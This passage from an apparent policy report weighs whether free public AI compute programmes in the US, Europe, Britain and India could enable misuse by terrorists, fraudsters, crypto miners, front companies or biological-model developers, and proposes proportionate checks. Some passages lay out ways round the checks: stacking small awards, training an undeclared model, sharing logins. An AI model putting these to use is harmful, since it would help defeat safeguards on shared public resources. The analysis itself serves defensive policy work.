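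| EuroHPC, Playground | 5,000 | Small firms and startups | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC, Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | Small firms and startups | Rolling, in order of arrival | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC, Large Scale | More than 50,000, for up to 12 months | Small firms and startups | Peer review | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
| UK, Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Researchers at UK universities, firms and other bodies | Short staff review, then partly by lottery | About a month |
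| UK, Rapid Access | 20,000 | Small and medium-sized UK-registered firms | Short staff review | 2 weeks at most |
| UK, Innovator (2025 call) | 50,000 to 150,000 | UK researchers in universities and industry | Review by other applicants | – |

The American figures come from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The European sizes come from slides published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. The British terms come from calls by UKRI, the country's research funder, such as *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

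At $3 per GPU-hour, the smallest fixed award is worth $15,000 and the largest Innovator award $450,000. Hours on several of the European and American machines are worth less because their chips are older or different. The Y Combinator company's job would slightly exceed the largest Innovator award but would fit EuroHPC's Large Scale route. A run like Kimi K2 Thinking's would need 20 of the largest Innovator awards.

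A few projects get much larger awards. NAIRR's "Deep Partnerships" can give selected teams access to thousands of GB200 GPUs, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Even 1,000 GPUs for a month would be 730,000 GPU-hours. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which closed to applicants in April 2026, offered up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's supercomputing capacity for a year.

The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government approved in 2024, pays part of the rent on chips supplied by private companies, rather than lending out time on a state supercomputer. Under the terms announced in 2025, it pays up to 40% for most users. The average price at the time was about 65 rupees (75 cents) per GPU-hour. The mission also supports a few companies that train models for Indian languages. In 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam AI from 67 applicants and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six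 months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. That is 120 times the largest Innovator award and six times what Kimi K2 Thinking's final run took, which is enough to train a large model from scratch.

Founders and investors interviewed by Kawale and Srivastav said that funded Indian companies could usually pay for compute but had to wait months for it. A public programme with its own machines can help such companies more than a subsidy, which doesn't shorten the wait if no chips are available.

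Granted argues that a shortage of GPUs was never NAIRR's main limit. It says researchers at smaller universities didn't know where to apply, had nobody to ask when a job failed, and couldn't count on the pilot lasting. Granted sells help with grant applications, so it has a reason to emphasise such obstacles, but the agency is spending its $35 million on support, training and a single portal. This spending would help a novice at a small college more than a startup that already knows how to train models and needs a thousand chips.

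### Passports, owners and addresses

Eligibility for the programmes depends mostly on where an applicant works or where its company is registered. NAIRR users must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US, but they need American citizenship only for a few of the machines. Startups and small businesses qualify if they have federal grants, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, so another agency has normally examined them first.

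Who can apply for EuroHPC computing time depends on the machine. For the EU's share of time on supercomputers acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU accepts applicants established or located in more than 40 countries, including Türkiye, Tunisia and Israel. Among industrial users, small AI firms and startups can apply for free time and others can pay for it, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland.

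To use the Rapid Access route, a British company needs a registration number, and the project lead needs a contract with the company that outlasts the project. Neither condition depends on who owns the company. Anyone can register a company online for about £100, though new directors have had to verify their identity since November 2025. The funder also expects applicants to follow its "trusted research" principles, which cover due diligence on partners at home and abroad.

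The largest awards depend more on who owns the company. Companies applying to the Frontier AI Grand Challenge had to be established in the EU, be under EU control and have a record of building large models, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

British subsidy rules could have the side effect of deterring sham companies. On the Gateway route, free compute may make up at most 70% of a small firm's eligible project costs for industrial research, and 45% for developing a product. A firm that receives 10,000 GPU-hours, worth about $30,000, must therefore show at least $13,000 of other spending on a research project, or $37,000 on a product, which a company that exists only on paper would have to invent.

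### What the reviewers look for

Most reviewers judge whether a project is useful and practical, and they have little reason to think about misuse. Staff assessing a Rapid Access application consider whether it fits the programme, whether the compute would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the applicant's compliance information. For the Gateway route, UKRI lists novelty, expected benefits and the government's priorities. NAIRR's reviewers look at the team's experience, the method and the estimate of resources. Projects on EuroHPC's Playground route go through only an eligibility check and a technical check, and don't compete with each other, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025).

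The Innovator route is more demanding. Applicants submit an ethical assessment, and reviewers judge whether they have identified the ethical problems and can manage them. The reviewers are other applicants, who each read about five proposals, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. They probably know the technology well, but few will be specialists in biological weapons or export law. Newcomers receive only part of the award until they prove that their project works at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours, so staff see some results before releasing the rest.

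A reviewer can judge only the project that an applicant describes. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used government-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The computing time was worth more than $150,000 and the coins between $8,000 and $10,000. The researcher said he had been running tests, but neither university had authorised them, and he lost his access. He broke the rules after passing whatever identity checks the universities made.

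Computing centres record which account ran a job, on which chips and for how long. Cryptocurrency miners stand out in these records because they run the same program continuously and may contact outside servers. A team that trains a different model from the one it described is much harder to notice, since both jobs may use the same software and keep the chips equally busy. The reports that the programmes require don't help much with this, because the users write them.

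### Compared with a commercial cloud

Commercial clouds check a customer's ability to pay more carefully than the customer's project. Someone who wants a few chips from a rental marketplace can often start within minutes with an email address and a payment card. Bigger customers have to talk to a salesperson and may need the deposit or guarantor described above, but the provider doesn't need to know what they are training.

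The law requires little more for rentals of this size. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs. The licence rule of November 2026 applies to data centres outside the US and begins at about 758 H100s. By comparison, the largest Innovator award equals about 34 chips running for six months, and a Rapid Access award equals nine chips for three months.

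For such amounts, the public programmes usually have more information about their users. NAIRR requires the names, roles and affiliations of all team members, including students, and publishes each project leader's name with details of the award. Both NAIRR and the UK's Gateway route reject personal email addresses such as Gmail.

Public programmes have less financial reason than cloud companies to check who their users are, because those users don't pay. A cloud company loses money when a sham customer fails to pay its bill. Public staff have to meet a deadline of two or four working days, and they lose nothing directly if a user isn't who they claimed to be. The UK's two smaller routes also allow any number of applications from one organisation, though subsidy rules still apply. Five successful Rapid Access projects would give a company 100,000 GPU-hours without the review by other applicants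 that the Innovator route requires.

### When the developer means well

Few applicants to these programmes intend harm, but others may misuse what they make. In 2021, for example, members of the volunteer research group EleutherAI trained the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on chips that Google lent them for free, and then published it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a forum known for racist abuse, and bots running the fine-tuned version posted thousands of messages there. A year later a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, and said it was based on GPT-J.

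Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 10,000 H100 GPU-hours, which a single UK Gateway award would cover. But the free chips probably made little difference in either case, because other open models were available by then and could have been used instead.

A specialised model is more likely to be the only one of its kind. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed a drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The scientists were preparing a talk on misuse and had thought little about the danger before. They withheld the details, and nobody made the molecules.

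Some public programmes push developers to publish their work. NAIRR requires users to make their research products openly available, and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge sought a commitment to broad access to the finished models. This makes sense for most publicly funded science, since other researchers can check and reuse the results. But if a model were trained on data about dangerous viruses, publication would let anyone download it, however careful the team that received the award. Before making an award, reviewers could ask whether the finished model would be safe to publish.

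A developer may also fail to keep an unpublished model private. In January 2024 someone posted an unreleased model from Mistral, a French company then nine months old. Its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Larger companies have leaks too, but small ones rarely have a security team. The chip shortage makes this worse, because some startups are signing with cloud providers that lack proper security, according to Hindustan Times. Time on a well-run public machine could reduce these startups' risk of theft.

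Finally, a developer may be getting compute for someone else, knowingly or not. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China, partly through a Florida company that presented itself as an estate agency but, according to the prosecutors, had never handled a property deal. That case involved buying chips, but a company could also rent them or apply for free access, then pass the login to another user.

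Honest companies can end up in a similar position when they rent out capacity they don't need. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. The original provider has checked the company it rents to but may know nothing about that company's tenants, and a startup with 20 employees is unlikely to have anyone who can trace the tenants' owners.

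## When would free public compute decide what an actor can do?

A free award of compute changes what a would-be misuser can do only if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The actor's aim needs more compute than it can buy or rent.
2. A public award is large enough to fill the gap.
3. The actor can pass the programme's checks or get round them.
4. No other input, such as skill, data or materials, would stop the actor first.

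If any of them fails, the award may still waste public money, but it doesn't decide the outcome.

The smaller routes in section 8 give 5,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours. In summer 2026 the British government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, from a total of about 8 million. At $3 an hour, the largest award would be worth $4.2 million.

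| Actor | GPU-hours its aim needs | What it can get without an award | Would an award decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist cell | Up to about 1,300 | 3,300 for $10,000 | No |
| Fraud ring | 1 to 200 for a campaign | Whatever its takings pay for | No |
| Cryptocurrency miner | As many as possible | None at a profit | Yes, but the harm is mostly waste |
| Front for a barred company | 3 million to 47 million for a final training run | 6.6 million a year at one site | Only an exceptionally large one |
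| Malicious group training a biological model | 70,000 to 1.5 million | Depends on its money | Yes, if it has everything else |
| Unfunded developer who would publish such a model | 70,000 to 1.5 million | Very little | Yes |

### Two actors who can already pay

A terrorist cell fails the first condition, because it can afford to fine-tune a small model and has no obvious use for anything bigger. The only thing it can't afford is running a model as large as Kimi K3 privately for weeks. A 10,000-hour award from the UK's Gateway route would run 16 chips for 26 days, or 39 days with the one-off 50% top-up that UKRI allows. The cell would want its own model to keep its questions secret, but it would be running that model on a publicly funded machine under a real name and an employer's email address. Paying $1,400 for a day on a commercial server would be safer.

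A fraud ring can run a whole campaign on ten old chips. If it moved into hacking and ran 1,000 agents, they would use about 4,600 GPU-hours a day, so a 20,000-hour Rapid Access award would last just over four days. The largest British award would last ten months. To win it, the ring would have to invent a research project that would impress other scientists, and its attacks on outside companies might then show up in the computing centre's network records. A ring that skilled would probably find it easier to earn the money to rent chips.

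### The miner

A cryptocurrency miner needs little skill and profits only when someone else pays for the chips, so an award of any size helps. The outcome depends entirely on whether the miner gets in and how long staff take to notice. At the earnings of 10 cents an hour assumed in section 4, a Gateway award would bring the miner $1,000 and cost the programme $30,000 worth of computing. Taxpayers and the researchers who didn't get those hours would bear the loss.

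### A front for a barred company

Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre outside the US can rent a Chinese company up to 757 H100s that are already there without anyone needing a licence. That comes to 6.6 million GPU-hours a year. The largest British award would add about a fifth to that. It would cover nearly half of a final training run like Kimi K2 Thinking's, but only 3% of a run of GPT-5's estimated size. A run that large would occupy every chip in Isambard-AI for almost a year. Collecting small awards would be impractical, since it would take 150 Rapid Access projects to reach 3 million GPU-hours.

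A few awards elsewhere are large enough to matter, such as Sarvam AI's in India. Governments usually give such awards to teams they know, so a front company would need real engineers and a record of building models. An actor is more likely to get access through a genuine winner that later changes owners or secretly shares its logins.

Other rules may stop universities on US blacklists from renting even a few American chips abroad. But the universities described in section 7 wanted eight chips at a time and could rent them in China for about $1.50 an hour. A free allocation would save them money without giving them a new capability.

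### Two ways to a dangerous biological model

The awards are large enough to train some biological models. Repeating the training of the smaller Evo 2 model takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, well within the range of the open access call, and the call's largest award would cover 93% of the compute needed for the larger version. Engineering biology is one of the call's six priority areas, so an application to train such a model would look normal. A competent group without money could therefore meet the first three conditions.

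Most malicious groups would fail the fourth, for the reasons given in section 3. An award of compute would be decisive only for the rare group of trained scientists who had everything they needed except chips.

An honest developer who plans to publish a hazardous model meets all four conditions more easily. The developer has the skill but not the money, and will probably pass the checks because they have nothing to hide. They need no laboratory, because they only want to release the model. Since they cannot pay for the compute themselves, they can build the model only if they receive the award.

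The strongest reason to worry about free public compute is that an applicant with no malicious intent could use it to train a model that helps people make a weapon, then publish the model. Nobody else would then have to pay for the training, including people who could never have passed the programme's checks. If another team would have released a similar model a year later, the award brings the danger forward by a year. A user would still have to make the weapon, so the award alone doesn't determine whether anyone gets hurt.

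### Putting numbers on the risk

The added risk from one applicant is the chance of admission times the change in the chance of success:

added risk = chance of admission × (chance of success with the award − chance of success without it)

Take the malicious group training a biological model, and call it a success if the group ends up with a model that really helps it. The numbers here are assumptions that show how the calculation works, not estimates. Suppose the group has a 50% chance of getting through review. Given enough compute, it has a 2% chance of success, because it probably lacks the data or the skill. If it doesn't get the award, there is a 40% chance that it finds the compute somewhere else, so its chance of success without the award is 40% of 2%, or 0.8%:

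0.5 × (2% − 0.8%) = 0.6%

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of admission | 50% | 20% to 80% | 0.24% to 0.96% |
| Chance of success, given enough compute | 2% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.03% to 3% |
| Chance of finding the compute elsewhere | 40% | 80% to 10% | 0.2% to 0.9% |

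Doubling either the chance of admission or the chance of success given enough compute doubles the answer. Most of the uncertainty in the answer comes from the group's ability, which is by far the hardest to guess. Two sensible people could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100, but they probably wouldn't disagree about the chance of admission by more than a factor of four.

Still, admission is the part a programme controls. If better checks cut the chance of admission from 50% to 10%, the added risk falls to 0.12%. The same checks would barely change the risk from the terrorist cell, because it is nearly certain to find the compute elsewhere and so the difference in the brackets is already close to zero.

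These figures are for one applicant. If such a group applied once every ten years, the original 0.6% would become 0.06% a year, but nobody knows how often such groups apply.

### Bitcoin, Dogecoin and a login page

The only clearly documented misuse of granted research computing seems to be cryptocurrency mining. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes how the bitcoin miner mentioned in section 8 was caught. Staff at a supercomputing centre noticed that his account had an open connection to a site outside the US. They suspected that someone had hijacked the account, so they cut the connection and warned other centres. Staff at one of these found that he had also been mining there, from his home and office in another state.

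He had mined about 78 bitcoins. Both centres froze his whole research group's accounts, and his own institution found that he had also been mining a second cryptocurrency on its machines. Investigators found too little evidence of unauthorised access for a prosecution, and he accepted a voluntary exclusion and community service.

Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014) reported a similar case, in which a member of the university lost access to its research cluster after using it to enter a mining contest. ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware* covered the mining attacks that shut down supercomputers across Europe in 2020. Those attacks were break-ins, so stricter checks on applicants would not have prevented them.

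The closest thing to a documented case involving a foreign military is an inquiry into ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme that gives researchers free time on university supercomputers, some of which contain H100s. In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to NSF that Chinese institutions on US blacklists had obtained login credentials for ACCESS. They included the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology and all seven universities closest to China's defence industry. A project's lead researcher must be based in the US but can add colleagues abroad.

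As evidence, the letter showed a list of institutions on the programme's login page. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) confirmed that dozens of Chinese institutions were on it. FDD's *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026) went further and said the universities had "standing access", though it also said the extent of their access was unclear.

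The list doesn't prove that, because CILogon, the service behind the login page, fills it automatically from a network of academic login systems. According to CARSI, China's academic login system joined the international part of that network in 2019. A university is on the list because its staff can use their own passwords to show who they are. That doesn't mean they have been approved, just as a website with a Google login button hasn't approved everyone with a Google account.

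But in February NSF gave the programme two weeks to act on international users, according to minutes published by ACCESS (2026). In May the House Select Committee on China announced that NSF had identified "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts (*Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing*, 2026). The committee didn't say how many users there were, whom they worked for or what they had run.

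ACCESS (2025) had already barred anyone associated with organisations on several US blacklists from October 2025. A week earlier, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) had tightened the programme's rules on affiliation and email addresses without cancelling existing allocations. Some of the ineligible users may have joined before the rules changed.

Other inquiries in Washington have counted joint papers and uses of laboratory facilities rather than computing time. The House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025) found about 4,350 papers from two years of research that involved both the department's support and Chinese partners. Roughly half involved partners in China's defence sector. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* reported that Chinese nationals had used the department's laboratory facilities more than 5,000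 times in a year, in person or remotely. Exchange Monitor also reported a complaint that three American laboratories had each taken part in a study that used a blacklisted Chinese supercomputer.

### What a clean record can show

There is no publicly known case of someone using a public award to train or run an AI model for terrorism, crime or a foreign army. This is less reassuring if staff would often fail to notice such misuse. Under the statistical "rule of three", if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The pilot of the US programme NAIRR has supported about 800 projects, so if none of them involved serious misuse, the limit is 3/800, or about 0.4%.

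That assumes staff would have noticed every case. If they would notice only one in ten, the limit rises tenfold to almost 4%, or 30 projects. They could easily miss that many if teams trained different models from the ones they described. So the clean record is decent evidence that serious misuse isn't common, but it can't rule out a few cases, and even one could do serious harm if it involved a biological weapon.

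### Freed money and new skills

Free computing time can help even an actor that doesn't need it, by freeing money for other uses. This matters most for companies with large computing bills. A company that would otherwise have rented 1.4 million GPU-hours could save $4.2 million and spend it on hiring engineers. If the company were secretly working for a barred developer, the savings would be a real help to that developer.

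British subsidy rules limit this a little. A small firm with the largest award would have to show at least $1.8 million of other spending on an industrial research project, or $5.1 million on developing a product, though universities don't have to show any. The British government's *Cloud access call* (2026) comes closest to offering cash. It offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of credit with commercial cloud companies, and a firm that already rented from one of them could use the credit to pay its existing bill.

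A second objection is that these programmes train people and produce methods that anyone can use. They do train people, since the Gateway route is partly for first-time users of AI supercomputers, and both it and the open access call welcome spending on staff training. Some trainees may later work for an employer that the government dislikes. But they could have learned the same things at a university or in an ordinary job, so a programme probably adds little to the skills a hostile state or criminal gang can hire.

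Published methods are a more serious concern. If a funded team found a way to train biological models with a tenth of the compute, a run like the larger Evo 2's would cost about $500,000 instead of nearly $5 million, and more groups could afford it. Checks on applicants can't prevent that, because someone can misuse a published method without ever applying for compute. Most such methods do far more good than harm, since honest researchers are also short of chips, and keeping every method secret would be foolish. This risk justifies asking applicants what they plan to publish in a few dangerous areas of biology, but it is a poor reason to give out less compute.

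### The cost of strict checks

Any check strict enough to stop rare bad applicants will also stop some honest ones. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 means harm, and a check catches 90% of harmful applicants but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 applicants, it flags about 51 people, 50 of them innocent. These rates are also assumptions, but the result is similar whenever bad applicants are rare. Staff then have to investigate all 51 or reject them all, and busy staff will be tempted to reject them.

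Recent American experience suggests that universities cut foreign ties when they face strong pressure to avoid risk. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal funding. The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026) reports that this led to more than 80 termination-related actions. Virginia Tech brought forward the closure of a joint undergraduate programme with a Chinese university. It also had to explain recent joint papers with Shandong University, which the US blacklisted in July 2026, although their active collaboration had ended in 2019.

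Some of those ties may have been risky, but a blacklist covers a current military project and a paper based on work that finished seven years ago alike. Pressure on such ties is growing. Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*, reports that NSF will stop the researchers it funds from working with any organisation on US government restricted lists.

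Simple rules can also block legitimate research. ACCESS requires an institutional email address, which keeps out most anonymous applicants but also independent researchers who have only a Gmail account. A low cap on award size would be worse because, by Puri's estimates, a cap low enough to stop fraud would also stop much ordinary research.

### The lightest check for each case

Each plausible case has some feature that a fairly light check could pick up, so a programme doesn't need to examine everybody as closely as it would a team working with dangerous viruses.

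| Case | Lightest check likely to catch it | Honest users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist cell or fraud ring | A named lead with an employer's email address | People without an employer |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Automatic alerts for unexplained load and odd outside connections | Almost none |
| Front for a barred company | A check of owners and all account holders, for large awards | Companies and international teams with large projects |
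| Malicious group training a biological model | A specialist who reads the plan and can inspect the data | Teams training models on sensitive biological data |
| Developer who would publish such a model | An agreement about release before the award | The same teams |

Many programmes already make the first check, and there is little reason to add more checks to guard against a terrorist cell or a fraud ring, since commercial providers often require less.

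Monitoring is the right way to catch cryptocurrency miners because it doesn't delay anyone's application. AVNetwork's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer* describes how staff at an American university became suspicious when its supercomputer was running at full capacity although no students, faculty or researchers were using it. It also helps to have a clear rule, such as the one in the University of Bristol's *HPC Usage Policy*, which forbids mining without prior approval. A miner then can't plead ignorance, and the university can suspend the account.

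To catch a front company, a programme has to look more closely at the people involved and at who owns the company. NSF's new measures for ACCESS include certificates that collaborators have no ties to restricted organisations, and a review of international users every six months. Northeastern University's *NSF to Bar Funded Collaboration with Entities on U.S. Restricted Parties Lists* (2026) says the wider ban will also rely on researchers certifying that they comply when they submit a proposal. Certification alone won't stop a determined liar, so someone has to compare the names with the lists and find out who owns the company. A programme could reserve these checks for awards above, say, 50,000 GPU-hours, provided it adds together all awards to companies with the same owner so that an applicant can't stay under the limit by applying several times.

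Monitoring is much less useful for biological models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a compute provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a model and how much compute the job uses, but can't verify what data the model learns from without direct access to the customer's code and data. Commercial customers have good reasons to refuse that access. A public programme gives the compute away, so it can require access from the few projects where it is needed. The open access call, like the Innovator route, has applicants review each other's proposals, but one biosecurity specialist could read all the relevant proposals in a call of that size.

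The same specialist can advise on whether the honest developer should publish. NAIRR's rule on open research products would need an exception for models like these. The programme and the developer would have to agree on the exception before training starts, because nobody can take back a model once others have downloaded it.
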